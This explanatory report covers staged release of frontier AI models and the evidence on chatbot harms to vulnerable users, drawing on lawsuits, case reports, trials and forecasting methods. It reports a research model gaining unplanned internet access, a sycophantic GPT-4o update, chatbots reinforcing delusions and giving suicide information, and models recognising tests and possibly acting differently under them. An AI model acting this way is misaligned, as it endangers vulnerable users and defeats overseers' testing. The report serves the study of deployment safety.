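Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would give companies and governments something like a stopping rule. It wouldn't cover a model that responds badly to a suicidal user, which can happen without a jailbreak.

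### Two sets of safeguards on one model

After July, Anthropic widened access in smaller steps. In August it let business customers use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Customers see the findings but can't give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a malicious user has little chance to steer the model.

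The September release let the public model, Fable 5.1, look for software flaws, which only the restricted version could do before. It still couldn't write code to exploit them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The hacking safeguards also interrupted programmers about 60% less often. The restricted model, Mythos 5.1, was open only to vetted US organisations at first, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access for foreign ones.

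By November Anthropic had two standing programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone on a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, but organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2 and show that they do legitimate security or biomedical work. When a question triggers Fable's safeguards, Opus 4.8 usually answers it if it is about hacking, and Opus 5 if it is about biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

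The restrictions make little difference for most work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The public may never get Mythos itself, so these access levels are more like permanent tiers than stages. Particular abilities move between the tiers as Anthropic learns to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. A company could treat teenagers similarly, giving them a new model for homework first and adding long personal conversations once it had evidence about those.

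Choosing the vetted users also gives a company a lot of power. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A hospital without access has to defend itself with weaker tools than one that has it. The later programmes at least let organisations apply, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

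### OpenAI's tiers and internal reviews

OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 to a limited group in late June. Washington had asked the company to admit only vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In August, OpenAI divided its security programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers and added a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

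The next model, Astra, was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that such a model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards. A general rule linking safeguards to capability is closer to a condition for release than the vague "calibration" OpenAI had mentioned to Fortune, although much still depends on who decides whether the safeguards are strong enough.

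Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber in November and gave it first to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Anthropic's vetted users get the same model as the public with fewer restrictions, so if they notice that it makes things up, Fable users should expect the same. OpenAI's approved users get a specially trained model, so their experience is a weaker guide to the ordinary one.

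OpenAI also takes its models through stages before anyone outside the company gets access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and the company now requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. It relies on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. During research, OpenAI confines the model to isolated computer environments. Once staff start using it, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely.

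These reviews address the risk that the model itself does something harmful before release, which customer vetting can't address. In September OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Staff can find this kind of problem, but they are much less likely to discover how the model treats someone in despair, because few people would confide in an experimental system that their employer is monitoring.

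OpenAI has started letting outsiders examine some of this work. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publishing results. It somewhat resembles the independent boards that oversee drug trials, but the assessors mostly examine the system rather than what happens to its users.

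### What security experts can't reveal

Suppose that 200 organisations each gave a new model to 50 employees, and that 5% of these 10,000 people were depressed. Those 500 depressed users would not be a useful sample if they used the model only to check code, because none of them would have asked it for help with their depression.

Some of the problems experts find would also affect vulnerable users. Engineers might notice that a model invents facts, ignores instructions or abandons a correct answer when someone objects. A model that gives in too easily about code may also give in to a user's delusion, so the engineers' findings would be a good reason to test for that. Their findings wouldn't show how often it happens late at night, after weeks of personal conversation.

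Fable 5 went straight from security experts to the public, so vulnerable adults got access on the same day as the rest of the public. The only new safeguards Anthropic described in its announcement were against misuse. The company also had wider safeguards, which it evaluated separately, but testing them was not the purpose of the two months of restricted access.

Fable 5's biology classifier, a deliberately broad safeguard against misuse, sent some harmless health questions to the older model. Anthropic later made it flag harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often. The classifier's error rate doesn't show whether the older model gave sick people worse answers.

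Healthcare organisations joined Project Glasswing in June, but they did so as operators of critical infrastructure, to protect software that hospitals depend on. The life sciences programme admits researchers for work that doesn't involve studying how patients react to the model.

OpenAI's 2025 work on distressed users is a closer example of relevant expertise. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped the company by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on what a good response looks like. They could recognise a dangerous answer to a person with psychosis that a security engineer might miss. But they judged text without watching patients use the model. A clinical early-access stage could go further by letting therapists use the model alongside consenting adult patients they already see every week.

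### Whether small improvements need a narrow release

A narrow stage arguably adds little for most new models. If a model can do only slightly more than models that are already public, withholding it prevents very little harm. The Amazon report is an example, since weaker models could find the same flaws. A company that tests a model thoroughly, builds strong safeguards and monitors use would also learn less from a few weeks with selected customers. Frequent releases also make long expert stages impractical. Anthropic released three generations of Fable between June and November, so with a three-month expert stage for each, the public would nearly always have been a version behind.

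Anthropic seems to have acted on something like this view. It released Fable 5.1 to the public and offered Mythos 5.1 to vetted users at the same time. It found in testing that the new model was more capable in biology than Mythos 5 but below the next risk tier in its safety policy, so Anthropic kept the same restrictions on research biology.

But a small improvement can still cross an important threshold. A model that can do nine of the ten steps in an attack still needs a skilled human, but a slightly better model may not. Small improvements also add up, and the improvement from one model to the next isn't always small. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the score rose from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 to 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 about two months later. A company could allow for this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full expert stage, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

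The argument also depends on companies testing and monitoring well enough to make staging unnecessary. Three days after Fable 5's public release, the government acted on a bypass that Anthropic hadn't blocked despite its own testing. The bypass seems to have been minor, but the next one might not be. A company can contain a problem more easily among 200 known organisations than among millions of strangers. This matters most for downloadable models, because the company can't withdraw them after release.

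The size of a capability gain is a poor guide to the risk of harm to users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was already public. The update hardly made the model more capable, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its measurements looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good.

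## What public use of chatbots revealed about vulnerable users

Once a company opens a chatbot to the public, it can observe conversations that security experts would never have had. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show possible signs of serious distress in a given week. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number of weekly users slightly higher.

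| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People among 800 million | People among 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 7 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million people. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). That would raise each number by about an eighth if the rates had stayed the same, but OpenAI gave no new rates.

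The last column matters for staged access because even if a company's first 10,000 users were a fair sample of the public, only about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is too few to learn how well the model responds to such people.

OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asking outside clinicians to review its definitions, and using a system to flag matching conversations. A flag isn't a diagnosis, since the system might also flag a conversation in which a novelist is drafting a manic character's monologue.

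The estimates could be too high or too low. If the system wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the users who have no signs of psychosis or mania, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people, which would be most of the 560,000. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it didn't publish an error rate with the estimates. The system also misses people who reveal nothing in writing, and the suicide estimate counts only users who were explicit.

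The figures also cover a single week. The total for a year could range from 1.2 million people, if the same people express suicidal intent every week, to more than 60 million, if different people do so each week. OpenAI could narrow this range using its own records.

None of this shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. In any week, some of 800 million people would be suicidal even if chatbots didn't exist, and some of them would talk to whatever was available late at night. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would need to know how the same people, or very similar ones, would have fared without it. The attachment figure comes closest to describing an effect, since nobody can get attached to ChatGPT without using it, but it doesn't show whether these users dropped their friends for ChatGPT or already had nobody to talk to.

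### How the models answered

Observing public use helped OpenAI improve its model's answers. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. The August score exaggerates how badly that version did in ordinary use, because OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory answers in real conversations about mental health fell by 65%. It didn't give the starting rate, so this could be a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

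OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. By then, ChatGPT had been public for almost three years.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for potential harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an automated tool to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgments and decisions to the AI. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. OpenAI counted users rather than conversations, so comparing the two companies' figures doesn't show whose users are worse off.

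Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential harm because they usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. They did find some users who acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others who regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the potentially harmful ones got a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use such ratings in training, so they can end up rewarding a model for the behaviour that puts some users at risk.

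### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had run into this problem a year earlier, with a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. It rolled out the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed with them.

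OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, and the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement alone, together weakened the main score that had been holding sycophancy in check.

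The update had gone through four kinds of check:

| Check | What happened | Why it didn't stop the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | The results were generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by OpenAI's expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |
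| Safety tests | They did not block the update | They focused mostly on malicious users, though they included questions about suicide and health |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the update | People often like a model that agrees with them |

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

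The expert testers came closest to catching the fault before release, but OpenAI had no rule about how much doubt should delay a launch. Requiring someone to investigate the testers' unease before launch might have been enough to catch it.

The easiest solution would probably have been for OpenAI to give the old and new versions the same 500 bad business plans and paranoid suspicions, and count how often each version agreed. That would have exposed nobody to harm. A bigger user trial would probably have made things worse. The company was measuring whether people liked the answers, so adding users would have made it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

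OpenAI said afterwards that it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users give direct feedback before a launch. A few thousand volunteers might well have noticed the problem, since it became clear within two days of the full release. But someone in a manic episode is unlikely to report that the model agreed too much with their plans.

Admitting vulnerable users last would have helped some of them. If OpenAI had kept the accounts it knew belonged to teenagers on the old version for one more week, those teenagers would never have received the faulty one. They would have lost little by waiting, because the old version still worked. The delay would not have helped adults in a crisis, because the company couldn't identify them in advance.

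A fault that develops over weeks of conversation would be harder to find than this one. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate models on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, because existing collections of general chats don't cover the same topics and emotional dynamics.

### Delusions in case reports and chat logs

Psychiatrists have started to publish cases in which a chatbot seemed to reinforce a patient's delusions. Journalists and some researchers call this "AI psychosis", although it isn't a recognised diagnosis. The published cases usually include another possible cause of the delusions.

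*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs alone could have caused his manic episode, but the chatbot may have made him harder to treat.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she reached hospital, which fits the idea that the chatbot contributed. But she also hadn't slept for a week and had cold symptoms, a slight fever and a fast heartbeat, and her doctors investigated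 physical causes extensively.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, but after six weeks he had improved only slightly and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His illness seems to have started before this heavy use, so the use can't explain how it began, though it may have interfered with his recovery.

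Larger collections have the same weakness. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found them through a survey, a support organisation called the Human Line Project, and journalists. Journalists had corroborated the events described in some participants' chats, so those accounts don't rest only on the users' word. But the sample leaves out people who felt fine after months of similar conversations, because they had no reason to volunteer.

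The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). That count can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows what share of all cases reaches the organisation. The same paper presents a mathematical model in which a sycophantic chatbot can draw even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. The model makes this mechanism more plausible but doesn't show how often it operates in real people.

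There is still very little research that could settle the question. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots with simulated users. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and intense use combine with the chatbot's flattery and false statements, but they call this mechanism provisional. The mechanism fits the three patients fairly well. For now, the cases are most useful to developers as a source of realistic test conversations.

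### Lawsuits over deaths

Some of the most detailed allegations come from bereaved families. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to a filing reproduced by George Mason University (2026), Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protects its chatbot's output as speech, that product liability law doesn't apply to a service, and that Garcia hadn't identified a legal duty the company had broken. In May 2025 the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage and let most of the claims proceed.

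In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. They didn't disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) had seen no further details. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The filings contain no admission of liability, so the settlement left open whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

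The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to a summary of their complaint in Fortune (2025), they allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, later confided in it about his mental health, and told it in December 2024 that he was suicidal. They say ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't, and that it gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm.

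OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. Both sides' counts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and say something dangerous in the next.

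If the family is right about the flagged messages, OpenAI could detect the danger but did too little about it, so better detection alone wouldn't have helped. If the conversations also shifted from homework to suicide, as alleged, a company that admits teenagers for schoolwork first would have to keep checking what they actually talk about.

Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update played no part in his death. Withdrawing it did not remove the kind of behaviour his parents complain about, which predated the update.

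Other families have brought similar claims, and California has combined many of them into a single proceeding in San Francisco. It included 19 lawsuits at one point in 2026, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. One concerns the death of a teenager, Amaurie Lacey. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group on the plaintiffs' side, describes that complaint as an attack on OpenAI's practice of releasing powerful products to the public and learning from what happens, which is essentially iterative deployment.

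More cases followed in October 2026, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said ChatGPT had made Mathias believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. As of 1 December, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances.

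The lawsuits also concern adult users and harm to other people. In Connecticut, the heirs of an 83-year-old woman allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). If they are right, failing to protect a vulnerable user also contributed to the death of someone who may never have used ChatGPT.

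The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They may be able to win by showing that the company misled people, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

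Trials could still produce useful evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents and complete chat records. Settlements and sealed filings keep much of this evidence from researchers. Even a verdict for a family would concern only one death and would not establish whether chatbots raise the suicide rate.

### What drug monitoring has that chatbots lack

Drug regulators also start from individual reports, many of them incomplete, but they have more ways to follow them up. In the US, a drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must report it to the FDA within 15 days, even if it doubts that the drug was responsible. This rule doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. When a user stops writing, a chatbot company may also never learn whether they died or lost interest.

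Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on news reports. If the number of entries about chatbots and suicide doubles, there may be twice as much harm, twice as many users, or more journalists looking for such stories. Undramatic harms, such as a student slowly withdrawing from friends, will rarely appear.

Researchers also need to know how many people were exposed. For a drug, they can often use prescription records, although nobody knew how many children had taken codeine when the deaths were reviewed. OpenAI publishes its total number of weekly users, but outsiders would need to know how many are teenagers, how many use ChatGPT for emotional support, and for how long.

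Roughly 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be about 800 more or fewer deaths a year. A few dozen lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raises the rate, lowers it, or leaves it unchanged.

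To do so, researchers would need a comparison group and access to the right records. The study of spironolactone in Ontario was possible because researchers could see both prescriptions and hospital admissions. With chatbots, companies have the conversations, hospitals have the diagnoses, and outside researchers usually have neither. Privacy is a good reason for caution, since a year of chats can reveal far more than a prescription. But researchers could learn a lot if some users agreed to have only their hours of use linked to their hospital visits.

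A company could create a comparison group by giving a new model to a random half of its users a month before the rest. Suppose 0.15% of users on the old model express suicidal intent in a given week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.165%, the company would need about 1.1 million users in each group, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. If the rate rose, the company would have to check whether the new model had just made people more willing to talk about suicide, which might be a good thing. A company can't make this comparison if it switches everyone to a new model at once, or nearly so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

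## Experiments and simulations with vulnerable users

Randomised trials can measure the effects of chatbots more reliably than records of public use can. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 completed the study. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

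The differences between these groups were small. Among people who talked for the same amount of time, those who used the engaging voice ended up 0.11 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were also 0.03 points less lonely, on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

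The result for voice is harder to use because it compares people who talked for the same amount of time. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4. If a voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, this comparison leaves out part of the voice's effect, and a company deciding whether to add a voice needs to know the whole effect.

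Heavier users ended up worse off. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, participants were 0.10 points more dependent and 0.03 points lonelier at the end, after adjusting for their starting levels. They also saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so, as with observation of public use, heavier use may not have caused these differences. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so either ChatGPT or the time of year could explain the fall.

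Participants who had used companion chatbots before were more likely to become dependent, and those who tended to get attached to other people were more likely to end up lonely. But among participants who were already dependent after the first week, the engaging voice led to lower dependence than text. So a company can't assume the most human-like version is the worst for people at risk. These analyses were exploratory, and some of the patterns may be due to chance.

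### Therapy chatbots

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. The 2025 trial had 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, of whom 106 got Therabot and 104 went on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

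Symptoms fell more with Therabot in all three conditions. Over four weeks, depressed users' scores fell by about 6 points on a 27-point scale, compared with less than 3 for depressed people on the waiting list. Across the conditions, the differences were roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a mental health treatment. Some of the difference may come from getting any attention at all, since people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing.

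In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate answers, such as medical advice. That makes 28 interventions for 106 users, or about one for every four. At that rate, a chatbot with a million users would need about 260,000 interventions. The trial tested Therabot together with staff supervision, much as RALES tested spironolactone together with regular blood tests.

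A general chatbot also differs from Therabot in its training, safeguards and users. Therabot's developers trained it on therapist-patient dialogues written by experts, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes prompts that direct users in crisis to help. The researchers also screened the users, who knew they were trying a treatment. Someone who opens ChatGPT for a recipe may end up talking about their divorce, and nobody has checked whether the chatbot is suitable for that. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports a similar distinction by Heinz and colleagues, who wrote that companies neither train nor evaluate companion chatbots for treating clinical-level symptoms.

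*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial in which 147 adults were assigned to the therapy app ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to neither for three weeks. On a 27-point depression scale, the ChatMind group improved by 0.47 standard deviations more than the group with neither, and the ChatGPT group by 0.44 more. The trial found no significant effect on a second measure of depression or on measures of anxiety and well-being. ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT, but with 44 and 60 people in these groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

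ChatGPT may therefore help mildly depressed people about as much as a purpose-built tool does. The trial is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT is safe for them. Kuta and colleagues recorded no adverse events, but with only 60 ChatGPT users, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 20 by the rule of three. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, August 2026) still described the safety of general-purpose models in mental health care as uncertain.

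### Who was missing from the trials

| Trial | People | Comparison | Length | Who was left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Text and two voices, three kinds of topic | 4 weeks | Under-18s, and people who skipped the daily task three days running |
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults | Waiting list | 4 weeks, then 4 more without prompts | Under-18s, and people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis |
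| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults | ChatGPT, or no chatbot | 3 weeks | Under-18s, and people in any psychiatric treatment |

Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the Therabot trial's registry entry, lists the trial's psychiatric exclusions. A later Therabot trial, for people with cannabis use disorder, again excludes people with current psychosis or a moderate or high suicide risk, according to the trial-listing site Power.

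The people at greatest risk were therefore mostly absent. Fang and colleagues listed no psychiatric exclusions, but at the weekly rates OpenAI reported for ChatGPT, a group of 981 would include one or two people with explicit suicidal plans and perhaps one with signs of psychosis or mania. Someone whose mania began in the second week might also have stopped the daily task and dropped out of the results.

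The researchers had good reasons to be careful, but some of the exclusions are crude. The trial by Kuta and colleagues would have admitted someone with untreated mania but not someone doing well on an antidepressant. Screening at the start also doesn't prevent every crisis, since Therabot's staff still had to respond to suicidal thoughts among people who had passed it.

All three trials left out adolescents. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed randomised trials in adolescents and young adults, so such trials are clearly possible. But Kuta and colleagues point out that a 2025 meta-analysis on young people included only three studies of generative chatbots, which compose their own answers. A chatbot that selects from prewritten answers can't make up dangerous advice, so we can learn little about ChatGPT from trials of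 that kind.

These trials provide little evidence about older people. Fang and colleagues found that older participants became slightly more dependent, but participants' average age was 40, and a lonely 85-year-old may be very different from a 60-year-old who signs up for online studies.

Clinics are one place to find people whom trials exclude. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) collected six months of data on chatbot use among patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. The data cover each patient at only one point in time, so they can't show whether chatbots helped or harmed these patients. But a clinic like this could run a trial with closer supervision than an app company can offer.

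### Judging answers against the user's circumstances

Developers can also test a model without exposing anyone to it. Kempermann and colleagues collected about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and money and had an AI model turn them into general questions. They paid people with professional experience in healthcare or finance to invent clients at three levels of vulnerability. An AI judge then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely the answer was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, and how good the answer's safeguards were. The judge rated the same answers about two points lower when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

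| Advice | Judge knows nothing about the user | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Money, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Money, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

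One invented user was a 17-year-old girl who had recently recovered from anorexia and asked how to lose weight without a gym. The model recommended eating less, weighing herself once or twice a week and measuring her waist. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could cause her to relapse. The model told people with a history of eating disorders to see a professional, but only at the very end of its response.

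Another example is less convincing. Kempermann and colleagues argue that a poor father with credit card debt would lose money by following the advice to put an inheritance into savings while he decided what to do. But the same answer also included advice to pay off expensive debt.

Part of the two-point drop may come from the judge's instructions. When the judge had information about the user, the instructions allowed it to subtract a point for high vulnerability and add one for low vulnerability. The instructions for judging without this information had no such rule. If the judge always subtracted the point, this rule accounts for about half of the drop.

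Adding personal facts to the question narrowed the gap between the two ratings, more for money than for health. With five facts, the average gap for highly vulnerable users fell from about 1.8 points to 0.8 for money, and from just over 2 points to about 1.4 for health. The remaining gap for money is no bigger than the one point the judge could take off, so it may not reflect any real danger. The remaining gap for health is larger than one point, so it is harder to explain this way.

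It made no significant difference whether the added facts were the ones professionals considered most relevant or the ones users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists mostly overlapped. But people may share less in practice than they say they would. A girl who has had anorexia and wants to lose weight might not mention the illness because she knows how the chatbot would respond.

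### Replaying real conversations

Invented questions may also differ from what people actually ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI that starts from real conversations instead. The company takes conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. AI graders count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the company uses these rates as its forecast of how the model will behave after release. Once the model is released, the same graders check real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

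Models can often distinguish ordinary safety tests from real conversations, so they might treat a suicidal test character better than they would treat a real person. A copy of GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The replayed conversations looked much more like the real ones.

Across three releases, the forecast rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the actual rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Changes are harder to predict, but when the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. On the behaviours where Williams and colleagues could make a comparison, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for an older test that used conversations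 in which earlier models had misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

The table gives the results for the three behaviours that matter most for vulnerable users, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraging unhealthy dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
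| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

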